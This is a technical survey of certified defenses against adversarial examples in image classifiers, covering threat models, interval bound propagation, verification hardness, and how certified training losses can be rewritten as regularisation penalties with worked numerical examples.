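# Certified defenses against adversarial examples as regularisation: the common framework and its limits

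## Adversarial examples, certificates and regularisation

A certified defense trains a neural network classifier so that a proof can show, for a given input, that no small change to that input will change the prediction. Researchers developed such defenses in response to adversarial examples, which are inputs that look the same to a person as an ordinary, correctly classified input but that the network gets wrong. The defenses work within limits, but a network with many provably stable predictions usually makes more mistakes on ordinary data than one trained without that aim. One way to understand this drop in accuracy is to treat certified training as regularisation, the long-standing practice of adding a term to the training loss that favours some kinds of solution over others.

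### Adversarial examples and the threat model

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used an optimiser to find the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network mislabel it. In every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that worked for each image they tried. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half the predictions correct, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

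Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. If every input of a linear function with $n$ inputs changes by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, and the average size of a weight is $m$, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. This total grows with $n$ even though each input changes by only $\epsilon$. For an image with 100,000 values and $\epsilon = 0.007$, the output rises by 700 times the average weight size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. A perturbation of that size, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from panda to gibbon. Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) reproduce this example in *An Overview and Prospective Outlook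 on Robust Training and Certification*.

A defense must specify which input changes it is meant to withstand. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) fixes a set of allowed perturbations for each input, which is the core of the threat model. This set is usually a norm ball, which contains all perturbations $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. Under the max norm, $\ell_\infty$, each pixel may change by up to $\epsilon$ independently of the others, so the allowed inputs form a box around the original. The $\ell_2$ norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Papers on images usually give max-norm radii as fractions of 255, the highest brightness value in an 8-bit image, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels. In the version of the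 threat model in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights.

The ball is an imperfect stand-in for "changes a person would not notice". Anderson and colleagues give the example of a stop sign with stickers on it. People read the sign without trouble, but its image lies outside any small max-norm ball around the clean image, so a guarantee for the ball does not cover it.

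### Margins and the worst-case loss

A classifier with $C$ classes computes $C$ scores, the logits $z_1(x), \dots, z_C(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest one. If $y$ is the correct class, the margin over a rival class $i$ is $m_i(x) = z_y(x) - z_i(x)$. The prediction is right exactly when every margin is positive. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the logits only through the margins, as the form given by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, makes plain:

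$$L(x, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i(x)}\Big)$$

Large positive margins bring the loss close to zero, and the loss falls whenever any margin rises.

Training for robustness replaces the loss at $x$ with the worst-case loss, the highest value that the loss takes anywhere in the ball. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a minimisation over the weights $\theta$ with a maximisation inside it:

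$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. If the inner maximum at some input is below $\log 2$, the network is robust at that input, because a single margin of zero or less would make the sum in the loss at least 1, and so the loss at least $\log 2$.

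### Why exact computation is hard

The inner maximum is hard to compute exactly. Most networks in this literature use the ReLU, the function $\max(0, s)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the network is linear on the inputs that fit this pattern, and a linear program finds the worst of them in polynomial time. But $N$ ReLUs allow up to $2^N$ patterns. *Reluplex* (2017), which presented an early solver for ReLU networks, stated that exact verification is NP-complete, but its proof was flawed. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired the proof in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, using the linearity of the network on each pattern. They also showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness.

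A small construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, makes the difficulty visible. Take any graph, give each vertex $i$ an input $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and let the network add up, over all edges,

$$\text{ReLU}(x_i - x_j) + \text{ReLU}(x_j - x_i) = |x_i - x_j|.$$

If the other inputs stay fixed, this sum is convex in $x_i$, so the output is at least as high at one of the endpoints, 0 or 1. Some maximum therefore lies at a corner of the box, where every vertex has the value 0 or 1. Such a corner splits the vertices into two groups, and the output counts the edges between them. Finding the network's maximum over the box would therefore solve Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph so as to cut as many edges as possible. The box is an ordinary max-norm ball of radius ½.

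Approximating a ReLU network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Soltanalian's main theorem shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, adding a little random noise to every weight does not make all the hard instances easy. These theorems concern worst-case networks, so training may still be able to produce networks that are easier to verify. Certified training depends on that possibility.

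### Approximating from below and from above

Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with the loss at an input found by an attack. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the ball, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves the result back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The network then trains on the attack's final input. That input lies in the ball, so its loss is at most the worst-case loss and may be lower.

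How far PGD falls short of the worst case is partly an empirical matter. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack based on gradients would do much better. Their evidence covers only what gradients can find, and *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an adversarial example that PGD missed. A small network still recognised a handwritten eight after 200 PGD steps with ten restarts at $\epsilon = 0.1$, but exhaustive search of the same ball found an input that the network classified as a two.

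Certified training approaches from the other side. It computes, for each margin, a lower limit that holds across the whole ball, and puts these limits into the cross-entropy formula in place of the margins. Since the loss falls as margins rise, the result, the upper-bound loss, is never below the worst-case loss:

$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; L_{\text{worst case}} \;\le\; L_{\text{upper bound}}$$

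A small upper-bound loss proves robustness, but a small attack loss shows only that the attack failed. The slack is the gap between the upper-bound loss and the worst-case loss. With more than two classes, some slack can remain even when the bound on each margin is exact, because the worst perturbation may differ from one margin to another.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to obtain such limits is interval bound propagation (IBP), which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron and updates them layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe the box that enters a linear layer by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, one entry per neuron. If the layer has weights $W$ and biases $b$, the box that leaves it has

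$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The centre behaves like an ordinary input. The radius goes through $|W|$ because, in the worst case, every input moves in the direction that pushes the output the same way, so the contributions add up and never cancel. A ReLU is simpler still: it never decreases, so applying it to the lower and upper limits gives the new limits. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

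*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark of certified training, illustrates the rule on the network $y = 2 - \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ with both inputs in $[-1, 1]$. The inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. Their sum has centre 0 and radius 2, so it lies in $[-2, 2]$. The ReLU maps this interval to $[0, 2]$, and subtracting from 2 gives $[0, 2]$ again. IBP is exact here because $y$ reaches both 0 (at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$) and 2 (at $x_1 = x_2 = -1$).

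Now let $y$ be the margin of a two-class classifier at the input $(0, 0)$, and let the radius be any $\epsilon$. The same steps give a lower limit of $2 - 2\epsilon$ on $y$. This limit is positive for every $\epsilon$ below 1, so the network is provably robust at that input for those radii. The ordinary loss is $\log(1 + e^{-2}) \approx 0.13$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ the upper-bound loss is $\log(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.31$, and the penalty is the difference between the two losses, about 0.19.

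In larger networks IBP is usually loose, because interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between neurons, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. In the toy network, $y = 2 - h$, where $h = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. If we add a layer that computes $y + h$, its true output is always 2, but IBP adds two ranges of $[0, 2]$ and returns $[0, 4]$. Further layers start from this inflated box and enlarge it again. Linear relaxations keep track of some of the dependencies, so they are tighter but take more computation.

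### The training method, the bound and the verifier

"IBP" refers to both a bound and the training method that minimises the loss built from it. The training method produces the weights. It uses the bound to compute limits on the margins during training, so the bound must be differentiable and quick to compute. The certificate comes later from a verifier, a program that takes the trained weights and one test input and tries to prove that the prediction is constant over the ball.

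Verification often uses a different method from training. Gowal and colleagues trained with IBP but gave each test image to an exact mixed-integer solver for up to ten minutes, fell back on a linear program when time ran out, and counted the image as attackable if both failed. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, allowed 1000 seconds per image for α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The proof depends only on the finished weights, so the training loss need not be a true upper bound. Several of the most successful recent methods minimise a mixture of attack loss and IBP loss that is not such a bound, and the certificates for their networks are equally valid.

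Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves robustness or produces a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may stop without an answer when its bound is too loose. α,β-CROWN starts with a bound that is quick to compute. If that fails, it splits the problem into cases, such as one where a certain ReLU passes its input through and one where it outputs zero, and bounds each case again. The number of cases can grow exponentially, which is why time limits are used. Li and colleagues also separate deterministic verifiers from probabilistic ones, such as those for randomised smoothing, whose certificates hold with a stated high probability.

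Even a deterministic proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network uses floating-point arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues revised the contest's rules for judging counterexamples this year because the classification of inputs very close to a decision boundary can depend on the details of the computation.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a given attack. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that the verifier proves robust at the stated radius. The true share of robust, correct predictions lies between certified and adversarial accuracy, and the gap between the two can vary greatly. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Mao and colleagues trained one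 network with PGD and another with IBP at $\epsilon = 0.1$. The PGD network reached 98.97% adversarial accuracy, but its certified accuracy was about zero; the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1000 seconds each. This network may be as robust as the attack suggests, but the verifier could not prove it. The IBP network had 98.27% adversarial accuracy and 98.26% certified accuracy, a difference of about one test image in 10,000.

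### Regularisation

A network with many weights can fit its training data in many ways, and some of them do badly on new data. Regularisation adds a term to the loss that is small for a preferred kind of solution, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets how much fit to give up for it. Weight decay, the standard example, prefers small weights:

$$\text{total loss} = L + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

Szegedy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST with three strengths of weight decay, dividing the sum of squared weights by the number of units in the layer. They then measured the average distortion at which their attack reduced training accuracy to zero.

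| Weight decay λ | Training error | Test error | Distortion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |

Stronger weight decay made the classifier harder to fool but less accurate, although the added term does not involve perturbations. Multiplying every weight and bias of a linear classifier by the same positive number leaves its predictions unchanged, so the decay must have changed the weights relative to one another. The distortions in the table come from an attack, so the smallest change that fools the classifier may be smaller than those listed.

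A penalty can also be far too strong for its purpose. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the sum of absolute weights in the first layer of an MNIST network, the training error stayed above 5% even with a coefficient of only 0.0025. Adversarial training with $\epsilon = 0.25$ gave good results on the same kind of network. They explain that the weight penalty overestimates the damage a perturbation can do and continues to shrink the weights even when the margins are already large enough.

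For some simple models, regularisation and robust training are the same problem. Anderson and colleagues cite a 1997 proof by El Ghaoui and Lebret that regularised least squares has the same solution as a robust optimisation problem, and a similar 2009 result for support vector machines. The correspondence is looser in certified training of neural networks, where the upper-bound loss is the ordinary loss plus a penalty that depends on both the data and the weights.

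## Rewriting a certified loss as the ordinary loss plus a penalty

Researchers described defenses against adversarial examples as regularisers before IBP training. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu and Huang, 2015) proposed a family of uncertified defenses that penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) derived a certificate for networks with one hidden layer and optimised it together with the weights as an "adaptive regularizer". The paper proved that no attack at $\epsilon = 0.1$ could raise the test error of its MNIST network above 35%.

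Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2021) make the general point in *Fast Training of Provably Robust Neural Networks by SingleProp* that many robust training methods, including IBP, amount to adding a regulariser to the standard loss. In the abstract of their first manuscript, *Efficient Training of Robust and Verifiable Neural Networks*, they had presented regularisation as a single framework for the common certified defenses and promised higher certified accuracy than existing defenses. In the 2021 abstract they omit the framework and claim "similar certified accuracy". The more modest claim is about SingleProp, their own penalty, which takes less computation but came out a few points below IBP at the training radius when IBP was also the verifier. SingleProp's performance doesn't affect the rewriting of the loss, which is a line of algebra.

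### The identity and its coefficient

Take any upper-bound loss and call its excess over the ordinary loss $L$ the penalty, $R$:

$$R = L_{\text{upper bound}} - L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L_{\text{upper bound}} = L + R.$$

The unperturbed input lies in the ball, so $L$ is at most the worst-case loss, which is at most the certified upper bound. The penalty $R$ is the upper bound minus $L$, so it is never negative. Training minimises $L + \lambda R$, where the coefficient $\lambda$ weights the penalty. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the upper-bound loss.

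For IBP, Boopathy and colleagues write the penalty as

$$R_{\text{IBP}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,L(l \circ y + u \circ (1 - y),\; y) - L(z, y)\,\big].$$

Here $z$ contains the logits at the unperturbed input, and $l$ and $u$ contain the lower and upper limits that IBP computes for them. The label $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term is therefore the loss of an imaginary output in which the correct class scores its lower limit and every other class scores its upper limit. The paper's main text gives the penalty explicitly only for IBP and SingleProp, so the claim about "many" methods still needs a derivation for each of the others.

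Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, a later version of their IBP paper, state their objective differently. They mix the two losses with a weight $\kappa$:

$$\kappa L + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{upper bound}} = L + (1 - \kappa)\,(L_{\text{upper bound}} - L) = L + (1-\kappa) R.$$

So $\lambda = 1 - \kappa$. They begin training at $\kappa = 1$ and lower it slowly to ½, which they found gives better clean accuracy. This raises $\lambda$ from 0 to ½, so the standard recipe for IBP training never applies more than half of the penalty.

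Treating $\lambda$ as a regularisation coefficient also suggests setting it as one would set weight decay, with held-out data. Boopathy and colleagues measure the loss and the penalty on a validation set in every epoch and use

$$\lambda = \frac{\gamma L}{(1 + \gamma) L + R},$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant. A penalty that is large relative to the loss keeps $\lambda$ small. As the penalty shrinks, $\lambda$ rises towards $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$, which is ½ for $\gamma = 1$. At the training radius this rule gave higher certified accuracy than the fixed schedule of Gowal and colleagues, except for IBP on the smallest MNIST network.

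### A two-layer example

A two-class classifier with margin $f(x) = 2x_1$ ignores the second input $x_2$. At $x = (0.5, 0)$, its margin is 1. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $x_1$ can fall to 0.4, so the true worst margin is 0.8.

Now build this function from two layers:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The hidden neurons compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the output layer adds them, so $x_2$ cancels. Both hidden values stay positive throughout the ball, so a ReLU between the layers would change nothing. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of $0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2$ and the output a radius of $0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.6.

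| | Margin $m$ | Loss $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed input | 1 | 0.313 |
| True worst case | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| IBP limit | 0.6 | 0.437 |

The penalty is $0.437 - 0.313 = 0.124$, and it splits into two parts:

$$R = \underbrace{(L_{\text{worst case}} - L)}_{\text{true cost: } 0.058} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{upper bound}} - L_{\text{worst case}})}_{\text{slack: } 0.066}$$

Over half of the penalty is for a worst case that no input can produce. For the output to reach the IBP limit of 0.6, $x_2$ would have to be $-0.1$ for the first hidden neuron and $+0.1$ for the second at the same time. The true sensitivity of the output comes from $|W_2 W_1| = (2, 0)$, where the effects of $x_2$ cancel before the absolute value is taken. IBP uses $|W_2|\,|W_1| = (2, 2)$, which takes the absolute values before multiplying, so nothing can cancel.

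The same function has a build without slack. With

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the same $W_2$, both hidden neurons compute $x_1$. Each has a radius of 0.1, and the IBP margin is 0.8, which is exact. The penalty falls from 0.124 to 0.058 although every prediction at every input is the same as before. So the IBP penalty depends on how a network builds its function as well as on the function.

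Both networks belong to a family in which the second column of $W_1$ is $(t, -t)$. The network computes $2x_1$ for every $t$, but for $t \ge 0$ the IBP margin is $1 - 0.2(1 + t)$. At $t = 4$ this margin reaches zero, and IBP can no longer certify the prediction, although its true worst-case margin is still 0.8. The ordinary and worst-case losses don't depend on $t$, so their gradients with respect to $t$ are zero. The IBP loss falls as $t$ shrinks, so training with it removes the unnecessary cancellation.

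Measurements on real networks suggest that training does reduce slack in this way. Gowal and colleagues trained networks with IBP, then compared the error rates guaranteed by IBP with those guaranteed by a much slower exact solver. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, the guaranteed error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$, it was 68.44% and 67.96%. At the smaller radius of 2/255, however, the solver lowered it from 55.88% to 49.98%, so slack still raised IBP's guaranteed error by about six points. These differences count only the images on which slack decides whether a proof succeeds, and an image can contribute a good deal of slack to the loss and still pass.

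The penalty also depends on how IBP bounds the last layer. Suppose the hidden values of the first build, $h_1$ and $h_2$, feed two logits, $2h_1 + h_2$ for the correct class and $h_1$ for its rival. The margin is still $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$. If IBP bounds the logits separately, as in the formula of Boopathy and colleagues, the lower bound on the correct logit is 0.9 and the upper bound on the rival is 0.7, which leaves a margin of 0.2. Gowal and colleagues subtract the two rows of weights first and bound the difference, which restores the margin to 0.6. They report that this step improves their results slightly but consistently.

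Doubling the coefficient $\lambda$ doubles the weight of a fixed penalty, while doubling the radius $\epsilon$ changes both the penalty and the size of perturbation that the bound covers. In the first build, doubling $\epsilon$ to 0.2 lowers the IBP margin to 0.2 and raises $R$ to 0.285, more than twice its earlier value. Standard IBP training ends by minimising $L + \tfrac12 R$, which is not always an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the first build it is 0.375, just above the worst-case loss of 0.371, but in the build without slack it is 0.342, which is below the worst-case loss.

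### The linear case

With a single linear layer and two classes, the penalty has a closed form and no slack. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the margin be $m = y(w \cdot x + b)$. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $\sum_j y w_j \delta_j$. In a max-norm ball the worst choice, $\delta_j = -\epsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w_j)$, costs $\epsilon |w_j|$ for each input. Added up, this gives

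$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} m(x + \delta) = m - \epsilon \|w\|_1,$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m + \epsilon\|w\|_1})$. For $w = (2, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the deduction is 0.2, as in the example. IBP computes the same deduction, since nothing can cancel within one layer.

The norm of the weights in the penalty depends on the ball. In general it is the dual norm, the largest value that $w \cdot \delta$ can take when $\delta$ has length 1 in the ball's own norm. For an $\ell_2$ ball, this is the Euclidean norm of $w$. For linear classifiers with the logistic loss, *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) bounds the adversarial training objective from above and below and concludes that it acts as a penalty on this dual norm.

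Goodfellow and colleagues gave the logistic case in their 2014 paper, but their printed formula mistakenly multiplies $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ by $y$, which would lower the loss instead of raising it for every example with $y = -1$. The correct penalty has no factor of $y$, because the worst perturbation also contains a factor of $y$ and the two cancel, since $y^2 = 1$.

Ordinary $\ell_1$ regularisation adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, and it proved too strong in their MNIST experiment. In the worst-case loss, the norm is inside the logarithm, so its effect depends on the margin. In the table, the clean margin varies while $w = (2, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ stay fixed.

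| Clean margin | Increase in loss, norm inside | Increase in loss, norm added |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.199 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.0015 | 0.2 |

The two penalties are almost the same on a badly misclassified input, but the penalty inside the loss nearly vanishes on a confidently correct one. Multiplying the example's weights by 10 makes the clean margin 10 and the worst margin 8. The worst-case loss then falls to about 0.0003, while the added penalty grows from 0.2 to 2. If every training input has a positive worst margin, the worst-case loss does not limit the overall size of the weights, and only their proportions matter.

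The first row of the table also explains why, as Goodfellow and colleagues warn, adversarial training worsens the fit of a model that already fits its data poorly. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes how adversarial training can go wrong in logistic regression. By the time the penalty starts to fade, few non-zero weights remain, and the updates change those few aggressively. The paper adds that inflating the margin between classes risks overfitting, whereas weight decay encourages underfitting.

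With three or more classes, the certified loss can again exceed the worst-case loss, even for a linear classifier. Suppose an input at $x = 0$ has margins of $1 - x$ and $1 + x$ over two rival classes, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. Each margin can fall to 0.9, but at opposite ends of the interval. The ordinary loss is 0.551 and the worst-case loss is 0.554, but putting both lower limits into the loss at once gives 0.595. Only 0.002 of the resulting penalty of about 0.044 reflects the actual rise in worst-case loss, and the rest is slack. This slack doesn't prevent the input from being certified, because both limits are exact and positive.

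### The theorem for support vector machines

A support vector machine is a linear classifier that usually minimises the hinge loss, $\max(1 - m, 0)$, plus a penalty on the norm of its weights. The hinge loss is zero once the margin reaches 1. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, whose journal version appeared in 2009, proved that this added penalty is exactly the cost of a certain attack. The attacker has a total budget $c$ to divide among all the training points. If no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, then for every $w$ and $b$

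$$\max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_i \max\big(1 - m_i(x_i + \delta_i),\, 0\big) \;=\; c\,\|w\|_* + \sum_i \max(1 - m_i,\, 0),$$

where $m_i$ is the margin at the training point $x_i$ and $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm.

The proof has two steps. First, a perturbation of size $\|\delta_i\|$ raises the hinge loss at one point by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so perturbations within the total budget $c$ raise the total loss by at most $c\,\|w\|_*$. Second, the attacker can reach this bound by using the entire budget on one misclassified point, where the hinge loss can rise by the full $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$. Such a point exists because the data are not separable.

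Certified defenses assume a different attacker, who can perturb each input separately by up to $\epsilon$. Suppose that three training points have margins $-1$, 1 and 3, and that $\|w\|_1 = 2$. Their hinge losses are 2, 0 and 0. An attacker who spends a shared max-norm budget of 0.3 on the first point raises the total loss from 2 to 2.6, as the theorem predicts. An attacker who can spend 0.1 on each point has the same total budget, but can raise the loss only to $2.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.4$, because the third point's margin falls only to 2.8 and its loss stays at 0. For this second attacker the norm stays inside the loss, as it does in logistic regression. It becomes a separate penalty only when every clean margin is at most 1.

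If each of $n$ points may instead move by the full $c$, the total allowance is $nc$, and the coefficient of the norm can be as large as $nc$. Xu and colleagues call this overly conservative. They use the difference to explain why, when the disturbance is neutral noise, a classifier with an ordinary norm penalty often beats one trained against separate attacks on every point. Their comparison gives an early reason to expect that guarding every input at once will reduce accuracy on ordinary data, though it concerns linear models and noise.

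The condition on the data also matters, because for separable data the regularised loss is only an upper bound on the worst case. If two points have margin 3 and $\|w\|_1 = 2$, a budget of 0.3 cannot lower either margin below 2.4. The hinge loss stays at zero, but the added penalty is 0.6. Xu and colleagues note that some common versions of the method, such as those with a Gaussian kernel, map the data into a space where it is always separable.

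Ribeiro (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, found that adversarial training in linear regression can match ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, or the Lasso, which penalises absolute weights. This happens when there are fewer parameters than data points, the radius is suitable, and the inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. When there are more parameters than data points and the radius is small enough, adversarial training instead picks the smallest-norm solution among those that fit the data exactly.

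### How much the identity explains

The identity holds for any loss, not only certified ones, because it just subtracts $L$ and adds it back. Adding 5 to a valid upper-bound loss, for example, gives another valid upper bound with a penalty larger by 5. The new loss has the same gradients, so it trains the same network, but it is useless as a certificate because it can never fall below $\log 2$. The effect of $R$ on training therefore depends on how $R$ changes with the weights, and its size is a poor guide to that effect.

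Adversarial training takes the same form, with the loss at the attacked input in place of the upper bound. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean loss and the attacked loss a weight of 0.5 each. In the notation above this is $L + \tfrac12 R$, the same formula and coefficient that Gowal and colleagues later settled on for IBP. The two methods differ only in $R$, which for adversarial training is at most the true worst-case increase in loss and contains no slack.

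Penalising the gradient, as Lyu and Huang did, fits too. For a small perturbation the loss changes by about $\delta \cdot \nabla_x L$, and the most this can reach in a max-norm ball is $\epsilon \|\nabla_x L\|_1$. The two builds of $2x_1$ show how the penalties differ at $x = (0.5, 0)$:

| Penalty | Build with cancellation | Build without |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss, $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$ | 0.054 | 0.054 |
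| Loss at the worst input minus $L$ | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| IBP loss minus $L$ | 0.124 | 0.058 |

The gradient penalty is slightly below the true worst-case increase in loss, so it isn't an upper bound and can't certify anything. An attack finds the exact increase in this linear example, but isn't guaranteed to in a deep network. Only the IBP penalty differs between the two builds.

Because certificates come from the verifier and not from the penalty, Boopathy and colleagues consider an approximate bound good enough for training with SingleProp.

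Their experiments also show that the choice of $R$ matters a great deal. They trained the same small MNIST network in several ways and used IBP to verify each version. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, IBP certified 12.26% of test images for the adversarially trained network and 95.37% for the IBP-trained one. The first figure is low partly because adversarial training does nothing to remove slack.

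## Penalties computed from the weights alone

For a linear classifier, a perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times a norm of the weights, whatever the input. Several certified defenses extend this idea to neural networks. They use the weights to compute a single limit, valid for every input, on how far a perturbation can lower the margin. These are the certified defenses most similar to weight decay. The limit must hold even where the network is most sensitive, which may be far from any real image.

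### The Lipschitz certificate

Suppose that the margin $m_i$ over a rival class $i$ has Lipschitz constant $L_i$. Then

$$m_i(x + \delta) \ge m_i(x) - L_i \|\delta\|,$$

so the prediction cannot change while $\|\delta\|$ is below $m_i(x)/L_i$ for every rival.

A single Lipschitz constant $L_F$ for the whole vector of logits is often easier to bound. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that an $\ell_2$ perturbation of size $\epsilon$ lowers each margin by at most $\sqrt2 L_F \epsilon$. In the worst case, the correct logit falls by $L_F\epsilon/\sqrt2$ and the rival logit rises by the same amount.

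Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so most methods bound it by multiplying the layers' constants. A linear layer's constant in the $\ell_2$ norm is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU's constant is 1. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together stretch them by at most 6.

The product is valid but often far too large. Take the absolute value, written as a small network:

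$$|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x).$$

In a two-layer ReLU network that computes $|x|$, the first layer maps $x$ to $(x, -x)$ and has norm $\sqrt2$. The second adds the two values after the ReLUs and also has norm $\sqrt2$. The product of the norms is therefore 2, although the slope of $|x|$ never exceeds 1. The product is too large because it includes the case where both ReLUs pass their input at once, which never happens. A chain of ten such blocks still computes $|x|$, but its bound is $2^{10} = 1024$.

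### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, used a local constant instead of a global one. For a network with continuous derivatives, they proved that the prediction at $x$ is constant up to the radius

$$\alpha = \max_{R > 0} \; \min\left\{ \min_i \frac{m_i(x)}{\max_{\|y - x\| \le R} \|\nabla m_i(y)\|_*}, \; R \right\}.$$

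The guarantee depends on the gradient only inside a ball of radius $R$, so it cannot extend beyond that ball. A larger $R$ allows a larger guarantee but may include steeper parts of the function, so the best value is found by search.

Their penalty aims to keep these gradients small. With $n$ training inputs and $C$ classes, it is

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{nC^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k,l=1}^{C} \|\nabla z_k(x_i) - \nabla z_l(x_i)\|_2^2.$$

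Like the loss, $\Omega$ depends only on differences between logits. But it contains gradients only at the training inputs, while the certificate depends on the largest gradient in a ball. $\Omega$ is therefore a proxy for the certificate and depends on the data as well as the weights.

Hein and Andriushchenko computed certificates for networks with one hidden layer of 1024 units, because the computation needed for their local bound grows rapidly with depth. For an unregularised MNIST network, the certified radius from the global Lipschitz constant averaged 0.69 times the radius from the local one. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty the ratio fell to 0.21, which suggests that the penalty flattened the function much more near the data than elsewhere. The penalty also improved the guarantees on MNIST at a similar or lower test error, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not significantly better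 than with weight decay or dropout.

They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. This is reasonable for networks trained in the usual way, but training on a global bound can change how loose that bound is.

### The semidefinite certificate

The certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues covers max-norm perturbations of the input to a network with one hidden layer. The margin over one rival class is $m(x) = v^\top \sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ contains the hidden layer's weights, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $v$ is the difference between the output weights of the two classes.

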